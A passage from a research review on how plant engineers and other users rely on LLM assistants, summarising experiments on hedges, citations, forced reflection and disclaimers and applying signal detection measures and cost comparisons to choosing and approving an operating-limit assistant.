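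*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM guidance that adapts to a pilot's workload. Eight licensed pilots worked through a preflight checklist in virtual reality while a sensor on the forehead measured blood flow in the brain. The system used this measurement to estimate how busy each pilot was, and an LLM chose whether to guide them with text, speech or a virtual pointing hand. With adaptive guidance, pilots spent more of their time at a suitable level of load for memory and perception, and finished sooner, than with unadapted or random guidance. These measures don't show whether a busy pilot would follow a wrong instruction. Finishing sooner could even be a bad sign if pilots save time by checking less.

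Jo's experiment is closer to what plants do with LLMs today. Ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline made 197 searches, half in English and half in Korean, for ten maintenance procedures. An LLM ranked the candidates but wrote no text, and the technicians read the procedure in a copy of the manual. The right procedure was among the top ten results in 90.9% of searches, and a search took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated that a search normally takes them about 6 minutes and took about 15 when they were juniors.

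The speed gain is probably real but less certain than it looks, because it compares measured times with times people recalled from memory. The margin of error for the success rate (86.0 to 94.1%) was also calculated as if the searches were independent, although they covered only ten procedures. The 18 failed searches are the most interesting cases for misuse. Jo counts them as failures of the search, but in real work some technicians would have searched again and others might have settled for a procedure with a nearly identical title.

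Published work on language models in air traffic control has so far tested the models, not the controllers. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models play the controller in conversations with pilots. They scored about 4.1 out of 5 for handling call signs and being concise, but 2.1 for operational correctness. The paper concludes that current models should stay outside the control loop, and suggests using them to draft routine transmissions for human controllers. The obvious next test is whether controllers would notice a bad draft, since the models are good at the features that make a draft sound right.

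Nobody appears to have published how often operators or engineers in nuclear plants, refineries or grid control centres accept an LLM's wrong answers or reject its correct ones. Nobody seems to have tested the method proposed in *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* with plant staff either.

### Two experiments on other automation

Signal detection experiments on simpler AI advice can fill part of the gap. Peters and Scharlau, at Paderborn University, tested whether telling people to be sceptical helps. Their 131 participants (61 students in the laboratory and 70 people online) sorted either geometric shapes into types A and B or pictures into real and AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session and with supposed AI advice in the second. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell to 75, 60 and 45%, and then returned to 90%.

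Everyone heard that the AI system was good but could make mistakes. One group also heard that its errors could be obvious to humans, that their intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

The warning didn't help. Advice raised the d′ for sorting images by 0.89 in the neutral group and by 0.85 in the sceptical group. The intervals overlap, and only one of the four sub-experiments showed the expected benefit. The abstract says the instruction worsened performance, but the discussion describes no change with a small tendency to worsen, which fits the data better. The clearest difference was that the sceptical group gained less from correct advice.

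That d′ describes how well people sorted images, not how well they spotted bad advice. Treating wrong advice as the signal, as a plant would, the acceptance counts for each group give:

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice rejected** | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| **Correct advice rejected** | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| **d′ for wrong advice** | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| **c** | +0.49 | +0.45 |

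These figures pool all participants, which tends to understate d′, but the groups' results are nearly identical. The warning made people slightly more suspicious of all advice and no better at telling good advice from bad. A single instruction at the start is a weak treatment, so stronger training might do more. A plant that relies on a line such as "AI can make mistakes" has little reason to expect even the small effect seen here.

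Zhou's experiment at Tsinghua University varied how an AI system expressed its advice. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which were in 30% of the images. The system was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. A simple alarm showed only "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images the system classified with less confidence.

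With the simple alarm, people and system together did better than the system alone at every level, but the advantage in d′ shrank from about 70% to 11% as the system improved. With the graded alarm and the 90% system, the students' average d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone, so they would have done better by always pressing the key it recommended.

It is surprising that the students did worse with the extra messages, because the messages showed which advice was more likely to be wrong. Out of every 100 images, 16 got a hedged message. Under Zhou's settings, the 90% system was expected to be wrong on about 6 of those 16 and only 4 of the other 84. Perhaps the hedges made the students doubt correct advice, or perhaps the students couldn't judge the difficult images any better than the system could.

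Six people per group is too few to settle the question, even though the difference between the alarms at 90% was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Zhou also excluded a student for being less accurate than the system, which is an odd reason to exclude someone from a study of whether people do worse than the system. The results on trust are weaker. Zhou reports that trust followed the same pattern as performance, but only one of 15 comparisons was significant, and chance alone would often produce one.

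### What may carry over to written answers

The advice in both experiments was wrong far more often than a good LLM is. About 20% of the advice was wrong in the Paderborn experiment and 10 to 30% in Zhou's, so neither shows how people treat a system that is wrong once in 50 answers. Participants could also see the whole image and judge it for themselves, whereas an engineer who reads a summary of a pump's history sees only what the model included.

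One of Zhou's alarm types hid every image that the system judged safe, so the students could not catch a weapon that the system had missed. Zhou left this type out of the d′ analysis because it changed what the students could decide. A summary that leaves out a bearing failure creates the same problem. If a test shows engineers only the summary, their results will depend more on luck than on judgment.

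A language model's answer can also be partly right, and the user can ask a follow-up question instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that conversation, complex text and the range of tasks complicate the traditional measures of overreliance. The finding that a blanket warning does little seems likely to carry over to language models, since it doesn't depend on images, but the exact values of d′ and c almost certainly won't.

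*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies with actual chatbots that are relevant to assistants provided by organisations, such as airline chatbots or employers' knowledge tools. General warnings about hallucination had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. In one study, a standard warning did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

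Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that experiments often confuse: whether users doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. All 18 studies in their table look at reliance, but only six look at checking and two at doubt. A plant can record all three by adding a "not sure" button and logging which documents people open. Suppose engineers receive 40 seeded errors, with these invented results:

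| Stage | Errors left | Errors lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| **The engineer doubts the answer** | 30 | 10 that she never doubted |
| **She checks it** | 24 | 6 that she doubted but accepted anyway |
| **She finds the error and rejects the answer** | 20 | 4 that her check missed |

A log of final decisions would show only the 20 wrong acceptances. The breakdown suggests that more time would help with six of them, that better access to sources would help with four, and that the other ten need something that makes the error visible.

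The review has no data from industrial plants, and most of its evidence comes from quizzes, searches and simulated advice. An experiment by Pak and colleagues comes closest to the signal detection approach. It mixed hallucinated and correct chatbot answers in a difficult quiz and measured users' sensitivity and bias. The review also cites a medical study with a result that testing the model and the user separately would not have predicted. Members of the public helped by leading models identified the right condition less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources.

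### Experiments planned at national laboratories

Yamani and colleagues announced two experiments in June 2025. In one, the researchers record the behaviour, trust and eye movements of people using a simulated chat assistant that colours its text by the system's confidence in it. The other compares university students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory. No results from either appear to be public as of October 2026.

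When the system was good, people did worst with Zhou's graded alarm. Colours are also a graded signal, which is a reason to take the colour experiment seriously. The critical cases will be wrong answers that the system colours as confident. If the experiment includes too few of them, colour will look more helpful than it is.

The comparison with laboratory staff could show how far to trust results from students, provided the researchers can separate expertise from other differences between the groups. INL employees are older than students on average and work for an organisation that develops these tools. Most have probably never run a plant. Giving both groups a short test of nuclear knowledge would help, because the researchers could then compare people with similar knowledge.

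PNNL's project is at an earlier stage. Dreslin and Baweja plan to interview analysts at four national laboratories about how they deal with uncertain information. The analysts will look at examples of AI output that express uncertainty in different ways, and say how they interpret each and which they prefer. The researchers will then group the answers into themes. When they published the design in July 2025, an ethics board was still reviewing it. In June 2026, PNNL's page for the report still described the results in the future tense.

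Interviews are a sensible way to learn what analysts mean by words such as "likely", because AI researchers writing a questionnaire could misjudge those meanings. But people may prefer a format that leads them to worse decisions, and researchers can't detect this through interviews. The researchers suggest a controlled experiment on trust, reliance and accuracy as a later step.

### Questions that nobody has tested on plant staff

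Perceived risk could make engineers rely on the model more or less, as it did in studies of older automation. According to Blanchard and colleagues, no study in their review compared high-stakes and low-stakes subjects in the same design. A plant could do this fairly easily by mixing questions about operating limits with questions about office furniture, keeping the model's error rate the same for both. If the engineers use the same criterion for both, they are either misusing the model on operating limits or disusing it on furniture.

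How workload affects people's judgment of LLM answers is an equally open question. AdaptiveCoPilot measured workload but didn't test whether people relied on wrong advice, and the experiments on advice had no distracting second task. The team could add one in a simulator, such as a steady flow of phone calls, and should again use both d′ and c to distinguish tiredness from leniency.

There is a little evidence on recovery after an error. In the Paderborn experiment, reported trust fell during the period of bad advice and had not recovered by the end, although performance and reported use had. If plant staff behave similarly, a survey of trust taken after the assistant made a mistake would suggest that they had stopped using it when they were using it as before. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* had 68 participants read an LLM's answers to 20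 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer, and rate their trust and the reliability of each answer. This design is good for tracking trust over time, but ratings don't show what people would do next, and a wrong trivia answer can't damage equipment.

Loss of skill has the least evidence, because it takes months or years to appear. The closest study, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026), concerns software engineers. Most respondents said they would not put generated code into production without human review, but 19 described behaviour that the researchers associate with overreliance, and some said they would delay work until the LLM was available again. These habits are self-reported, and preferring a tool doesn't prove that someone can no longer manage without it.

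In a plant, engineers who lost skill would also be worse at checking the model. An engineer who no longer diagnoses pumps herself has less knowledge to help her notice a wrong diagnosis, so her d′ could fall even if the model stays the same. To detect this, a plant would have to test her unaided diagnosis before the assistant arrives and again every year or so, along with colleagues who don't use it. It is probably too late to take the first measurement for document search, since nearly every US reactor has already been offered such tools. Troubleshooting assistants are only now reaching plants, so many plants could still take it for those.

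## Changing how people rely on the model

Once a plant has measured how its staff rely on an assistant, it can choose a remedy that fits the problem. An engineer with a low d′ has trouble telling wrong answers from correct ones, so urging her to be careful will only make her reject more of both. She needs better evidence about each answer, such as the passage it came from. An engineer with a high d′ and a misplaced criterion notices the doubtful answers but acts on her doubts too rarely or too often. She needs to know how often the model is wrong at the task and how serious the consequences of an error are.

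Many published remedies aim only to reduce wrong acceptances, but a plant should also count needless rejections and the time people take. A remedy that lowers one kind of error and raises the other has mostly shifted people's criterion for accepting answers, which helps only if the criterion was in the wrong place. If both kinds of error fall, people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The values of d′ and c below are rough because they come from published group averages, but they help separate these two effects. As before, a positive c means that people lean towards accepting.

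### Putting the model's doubt into words

The easiest way to warn a user about a particular answer is to hedge with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Users tend to read a plain statement as a confident one, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, so every answer from a model that never hedges will sound confident.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the early large experiments on hedging. In it, 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but").

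People who saw plain answers got 64% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 73%, about the same as the 74% among people who had no assistant at all. Impersonal hedges gave 68%, which was not significantly better than plain answers. An exploratory analysis shows what happened to each kind of error:

| Answers shown | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
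| First-person group, no hedge | 56% | 8% | 1.26 | +0.79 |
| First-person group, hedge | 48% | 11% | 1.29 | +0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 67% | 5% | 1.18 | +1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 52% | 17% | 0.91 | +0.50 |

The hedges made people more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was expected, because Kim and colleagues chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was correct. The extra suspicion still helped, because the assistant was wrong half the time and people were strongly inclined to accept its answers.

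With a good model, the same shift could be harmful overall. Suppose a plant put a first-person hedge on all 1,000 answers from a model that is right 98% of the time. If staff reacted as these participants did, they would avoid about 1.7 wrong acceptances and make about 29 more needless rejections. This would be worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance did at least 17 times as much harm as a needless rejection. With impersonal hedges, the ratio would have to be about 38. Impersonal hedges also raised the average time per question from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes, while the increase for first-person hedges was smaller and not significant.

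A hedge that appears mainly on wrong answers should do better. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI "worker" picks and places it. The 210 UK participants took the role of the person giving instructions. After each move, they chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the worker to explain, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece in only 36% of moves.

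| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves not accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 21% | 0.02 | +0.79 |
| Message and exact description of the piece | 57% | 21% | 0.61 | +0.49 |
| Description and accurately placed hedges | 36% | 26% | 0.98 | +0.14 |
| Description and hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 40% | 0.25 | +0.13 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 30% | 35% | 0.90 | −0.07 |

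The researchers placed the accurate hedges themselves, on about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. The model's own hedges appeared whenever its stated uncertainty was above a threshold. Both kinds made people equally suspicious, with a c of about +0.13, but only the accurate ones focused that suspicion on the wrong moves. Compared with the description alone, the model's own hedges prevented a few acceptances of wrong moves and nearly doubled the share of correct moves that people didn't accept. In some of those cases people only asked for an explanation, which does less harm than a rejection, but the moves needed no attention.

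A plant can copy the exact description, which reduced wrong acceptances by 21 percentage points with almost no increase in needless rejections. For a document assistant, the equivalent would be to state which plant, unit, document and revision a value comes from. A plant can't copy the accurate hedges, because anyone who knew which answers were wrong would correct them instead.

Poelitz and colleagues also found that the models became less certain when the instructions were vague, but hardly at all when the board contained similar pieces. Yet similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. Plant records are full of near-duplicates, such as procedures with almost the same title or the same pump on two units. A model's hedges may be least useful when it has to tell these apart.

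A plant also can't assume that an untested model will hedge sensibly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Before switching hedges on, the team should check in the exam results whether the hedged answers were wrong more often than the rest.

A plant could tell staff how reliable the model is overall instead of hedging particular answers. Kellij and Kerstholt, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested this in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*. Their 606 participants, from a public panel, watched a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency. Some learned beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% correct, and some of these also saw its text coloured by certainty. Neither the accuracy figure nor the colouring had a significant effect on trust.

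This is weaker evidence against reliability figures than it seems. People who received no figure guessed on average that the chatbot was 68 to 69% reliable, and those who received one put it at 70 to 73%, so the figure mostly matched what people already assumed. Only about half of those who received it later remembered getting any information about reliability. An engineer who expects 95 correct diagnoses in 100 from a model that gets 80 right would learn much more from the figure. Kellij and Kerstholt also measured trust and intended actions, not whether people accepted correct or wrong answers. INL's planned experiment with coloured text could fill that gap, since it will record behaviour.

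### Why a citation helps only if someone opens it

A citation makes an answer look well founded, whether or not the answer is right. The cited source can show that the answer is wrong, but only to someone who reads it. The title alone can sometimes help, for instance if an engineer notices that a value for her plant comes from a generic document. Otherwise, a citation that readers don't open mostly makes them more likely to accept the answer.

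*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that adding citations to ChatGPT's answers raised people's trust, even when the citations were random. In the study, 303 people asked their own questions and received answers with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one.

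Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Those who checked reported less trust, perhaps because of what they found or because doubtful people check more. Ding and colleagues measured only trust, so their experiment can't show which kind of error the citations caused or prevented. The researchers found even the relevant links by web search after ChatGPT had written the answers, so those links were not the answers' real sources.

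More recent figures are only slightly better. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chat assistants and found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on all of them. Engagement was highest on ChatGPT, where users hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Users were still highly satisfied.

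The best evidence on both kinds of error comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which 308 US adults answered factual questions with help from an assistant that was wrong half the time. Error rates were high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

| The assistant's response | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
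|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78% | 33% |
| Answer and explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Answer and sources | 68% | 27% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

Showing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones, which few remedies do. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. Explanations that contradicted themselves were the exception, and people accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with them, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

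Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open one, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they had sources but left them closed. They also rejected fewer correct answers (18% compared with 25%), but spent 2.11 minutes on a question instead of 1.08. Participants chose when to open a source, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

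People who opened a source still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, which is worrying because the sources were mostly accurate. Evidently, people can open a page without finding the relevant sentence. A plant can help by linking to the exact passage instead of a 500-page report.

These figures also suggest that with an accurate model, the main benefit of checking may be fewer needless rejections. Suppose people opened a source for each of 100 answers from a model that is right 98% of the time. If the differences above held, this would take about 100 extra minutes and prevent, on average, about seven needless rejections and 0.25 wrong acceptances.

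Hedges might encourage people to open the cited sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), a workshop study, tested hedges together with citations. Adding the phrase "I'm not sure" raised the share of answers whose citation people opened from 30% to 70%. After opening a citation, people accepted 58% of the answers if it matched and 16% if it was unrelated.

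This pilot had six participants, and its averages are hard to reconcile. Taken at face value, they imply that when people did not open the citation, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of answers with a matching one. They should not have been able to tell the two apart without opening the citations.

An answer can be correct even if its citation doesn't match. Half of the answers in the pilot were correct, but Sohn and colleagues report acceptance by whether the citation matched, not by whether the answer was right. So some of the rejections they count as good judgment were probably needless, like rejecting the correct 54 psig for Farley's containment because the model cited a table instead of a page. Using hedges to prompt checks is sensible, but it needs a proper trial.

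### Making people think before they accept

Forced reflection makes users think before accepting an answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first or write down why the model could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. It also notes that in earlier research, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating.

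*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies on 400 US participants. Everyone answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong by design, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion.

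These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Advice | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed. Both also seem to have made people ignore more correct advice, although those increases were not statistically significant. The trade-off was clear in the jar task, where implicit answers cut the share of bad advice that people followed from 85% to 57% but raised the share of good advice that they ignored from 9% to 33%. These figures count any movement towards the advice as following it.

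Implicit answers also took the most time. Bo and colleagues divided the time each person spent on the advice by the time they spent on their first answer, and in the jar task implicit answers nearly doubled this ratio. Highlighting also took significantly longer than plain advice, while the disclaimer added little time. Some people probably ignored the implicit answer simply because working it out was too much trouble.

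Results from professional settings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk decisions in which three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work in which such designs made automation bias worse. It also warns of "alert fatigue", in which physicians stop paying attention to warnings when there are too many.

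Making answers easier to check is more promising. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Engineers will probably skip a check that takes longer than looking up the answer, so a plant can judge any design by comparing the two times.

Forced reflection suits diagnosis better than document search. An experienced engineer can write down in seconds why she thinks a pump is vibrating, but she would have to look up an operating limit before giving her own answer.

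### Disclaimers and training

The disclaimer took almost no effort to add and was the only remedy in the experiment by Bo and colleagues that lowered both error rates on the logic questions, but the evidence for it is too weak to rely on. The researchers compared each of the three remedies with plain advice four times on their overall measure, once for the logic questions and three times for the jars. Only one of the 12 comparisons was significant (p = 0.04), which could easily be due to chance. A similar warning, the sceptical instruction in the Paderborn experiment, did not help. Bo and colleagues also expect people to get used to a fixed disclaimer and ignore it.

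There is even less evidence on training. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned how language models work by role-playing one being trained, while 133 did a comparison activity. The first group scored higher on self-reported AI literacy (55.2 against 51.4). Trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both activities discussed AI's limitations. The experiment was about persuasion, so it doesn't show whether either group would accept fewer wrong answers. Nobody appears to have published a trial that trained industrial staff and then counted both kinds of error.

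For now, the diagnosis is the best guide to what a course should teach. Engineers with a misplaced criterion need the exam results for each task they use the model for, together with the cost ratio. Those with a low d′ need practice on the model's own wrong answers, mixed with correct ones, and should find out soon after each decision whether the answer was right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely on AI too much. A drill could also train staff if they see their results. Like any test of reliance, it needs errors as well as correct answers, including some correct answers that look odd. The report warns that people delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so remedies that make them work without it also remove some of its benefits.

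### Whether the results apply to trained staff

These experiments may be weak evidence of how engineers in a plant would rely on a model. Most participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to answer questions about unfamiliar subjects and given advice that was wrong about half the time. An engineer knows the equipment, follows procedures and has colleagues who check her work.

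The objection is right about the size of the effects, and some evidence suggests that training protects people. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among the residents with more training, but with so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller.

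But training doesn't make people immune to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

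This comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. For language models, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias even when the LLM was wrong.

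Procedures and independent checks are a better defence than expertise alone, and most of these experiments left them out. A second reader who hadn't seen the same suggestion might have caught many of the radiologists' errors. But people don't always carry out the checks they are supposed to, even in aviation, medicine and the military, which depend heavily on procedures. A 2010 review of automation in those fields by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people tended to skip independent checks of automated advice, especially when their mental workload was high.

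Some findings should hold for anyone. An expert can't use randomly placed hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones, and she can't find an error by checking a source she never opens. Other remedies may work better for experts than they did for the public. An engineer who opens the safety analysis report knows where to look and what the number means, so she should catch far more than the 37% of wrong answers that the public rejected after opening a source. The published figures probably underestimate how much good evidence would help plant staff, but only a test at the plant can measure by how much.

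### Choosing a remedy for an operating-limit assistant

Suppose a plant has an assistant that finds operating limits in its documents and links to them. All the figures in this example are invented. The assistant is right 98% of the time. Accepting a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which wastes 20 minutes on looking up the limit by hand. In a test, engineers rejected 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Their d′ is 1.12, so they are not very good at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Their c is +1.08, while the best criterion is about −0.02, so they are also too trusting.

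The team considers three remedies. It could train the engineers so well that they adopt the best criterion, though their d′ would stay the same. It could make them look up each limit themselves before they see the model's answer. Or it could display the source passage next to every answer, with the plant, document number and revision. The team assumes that engineers who read the passage take one minute to do so, catch 80% of the errors and reject 1% of the correct answers.

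For 1,000 answers, with costs in units of one needless rejection:

| Remedy | Wrong acceptances | Needless rejections | Cost of reading | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14 | 49 | 0 | 749 |
| Perfect training on reliability and stakes | 5.6 | 288 | 0 | 569 |
| Own lookup before every answer | 0 | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Source passage beside every answer | 4 | 10 | 50 | 260 |

Displaying the passage is clearly the best choice under these assumptions, although reading it takes about 17 hours in total. Forced reflection would be worse than doing nothing, because the engineers would have to look up all 980 limits the model had right. Even perfect training would help much less than displaying the passage, because engineers who can't tell which answers are wrong have to reject hundreds of correct ones to catch a few more errors.

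The result depends on engineers reading the passages. If the plant put each passage behind a link and engineers opened only a quarter of the links, the total cost would be about 627, which is worse than perfect training. If the passages were shown on the screen and engineers read half of them, the total cost would be about 505. The plant should therefore display the passages by default.

Showing the source passage helps only if the passage reveals the error. In the Farley case, an engineer could have seen that 55 psig was in square brackets in a generic document. If the search returns an obsolete revision of the right document, the passage will agree with the wrong answer, so the screen should also show whether a newer revision exists. The team should leave hedges switched off unless the exam shows that they appear mostly on wrong answers.

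The 80% catch rate is the assumption most worth testing. The team can randomly assign engineers to the old screen or the new one, give both groups the same mix of correct and deliberately wrong answers, and record how often they accept wrong answers, how often they reject correct ones, and how long they take. If the catch rate rises from 30% to 80%, about 15 independent judgments of wrong answers per group would probably be enough to show an improvement. If it rises only to 50%, the team would need nearly 100 per group, and the new screen would be barely better than perfect training.

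## Approving the system and repeating the measurements

After measuring the model and the people who use it, a plant has to decide for each task whether to deploy the assistant, restrict it or withdraw it. The decision depends on the task as well as the results, because catching 80% of the model's errors may be good enough for one task and far too low for another. The decision will also go out of date as the model, the documents and the staff change.

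### Turning the results into a decision

A reasonable test is whether staff who use the assistant do less harm and waste less time than staff who work by hand. For example, the invented operating-limit assistant is right 98% of the time. If each needless lookup counts as one unit of loss, working by hand leads to a loss of 980 units per 1,000 questions, as before.

The estimated cost ratio for a wrong limit depended on the checks that came later. With the same catch rates as before, the three ratios lead to three different decisions:

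| Checks after the engineer accepts the answer | Ratio | Cost with links only | Cost with the source passage displayed | Cost by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plant reviewers and the NRC | 60 | 889 | 300 | 980 |
| Two independent plant reviewers | 175 | 2,499 | 760 | 980 |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 1,300 | 18,249 | 5,260 | 980 |

At a ratio of 60, the assistant is worth using with either screen, though displaying the passage is much better. At 175, the plant should approve it only with the passage displayed. At 1,300, engineers should look up limits themselves and use the assistant at most to find the right document. The comparison assumes that engineers never make mistakes when they look up limits by hand, which makes the old method look better than it is. Even one wrong lookup in 1,000 would raise the cost of manual lookup in the last row only to 2,280, so the decision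 would be the same.

The 80% catch rate in the middle row is uncertain. If it comes from a test with 40 wrong answers, its 95% interval is about 65 to 90%. At a ratio of 175, engineers have to catch at least 74% of the errors for the assistant to be worth using, so the test can't show whether it is. The plant could approve a trial in which a second person looks up every limit by hand while the team collects more data. If the true catch rate is 80%, the team would need roughly 170 judgments of wrong answers, most of them seeded.

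A plant should deploy the assistant for a task if it does better than working by hand even under pessimistic assumptions about the error rates and the cost ratio. If it does so only under some condition, such as with a particular screen or a second lookup, the plant should restrict it to that condition. If it does worse than working by hand even under optimistic assumptions, the plant should withdraw it.

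### Choosing evaluations with GAINE

INL published its GAINE framework in July 2026 to help developers choose which evaluations a nuclear language model needs. Boring and colleagues adapted it from an older guide to evaluating control rooms. It divides a model's life into four phases and distinguishes three types of evaluation:

| | Data | Development | Deployment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
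| **Verification** | Are the data correct? | Are the model and its training correct? | Does the system work within its guardrails? | Does it still? |
| **Validation** | Do the data represent real use? | Does the model do the task correctly? | Does the system work for users on actual tasks? | Does it still? |
| **Benchmarking** | How do the data compare in quality and coverage? | How does the model compare with rivals and earlier versions? | How does the system compare with earlier releases? | Has performance drifted? |

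Each of the 12 cells has an automated version and a human one. For example, software validates a system in service by monitoring it continuously, and people validate it by periodically auditing how users work with it. A signal detection test with plant staff would be human validation at deployment, and repeating the model's exam after each update would be benchmarking during monitoring.

Human evaluation is sometimes the only kind available. INL is digitising records from 52 historic research reactors. Many of the records predate any standard way of classifying them, so experts have to sort them before software can check their quality.

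Boring and colleagues also applied the framework to a small language model based on MIRACLE, which screened condition reports before INL adapted it to find and summarise documents in the NRC's public library. They compared two versions, one whose nuclear training had replaced its general knowledge and one that kept both nuclear and general knowledge. This was the work in which automated scores did not always match users' trust, but the paper describes the mismatch only briefly, so its size is hard to judge.

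If a model's exam score and its results with users disagree, averaging them would hide the reason. When the exam score is good but the results with users are poor, the model may be making errors that are hard to notice, or users may be rejecting its correct answers. These problems need different remedies.

GAINE names families of evaluations but not specific measures, which Boring and colleagues leave to future guidance. GAINE also sets no pass mark for accuracy or reliance. It lets developers match the effort to the risk, so a minor update to an established model may need only a few tests to confirm that it hasn't got worse. This is a sensible way to save money, but a test that looks only for deterioration will miss an improvement that makes the plant's checking rules too strict.

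### Scoring how much is known

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) scores how thoroughly a system's trustworthiness for a particular task has been established. The researchers are mostly from Sandia and Los Alamos National Laboratories. The model has five dimensions, each with four levels: not addressed, basic, systematic and comprehensive. A system reaches a level only if it meets all of that level's criteria.

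In one example, a nonproliferation analyst uses ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to answer questions about nuclear science:

| Dimension | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | Results existed for general science questions but not for this task |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | Researchers had studied both, but not on nuclear questions |
| Transparency | 1 | The model could explain its answers afterwards, but its internal weights were private |
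| Safety and security | 2 | OpenAI had guardrails, but users couldn't verify its security measures |
| Usability | 3 | The interface was intuitive, with documentation and user feedback |

GPT-4 is an old model, so these levels are weak evidence about today's assistants. The reasons for them are still useful, because a newer model with better general scores would stay at level 2 for performance until someone tested it on the analyst's questions and estimated the uncertainty.

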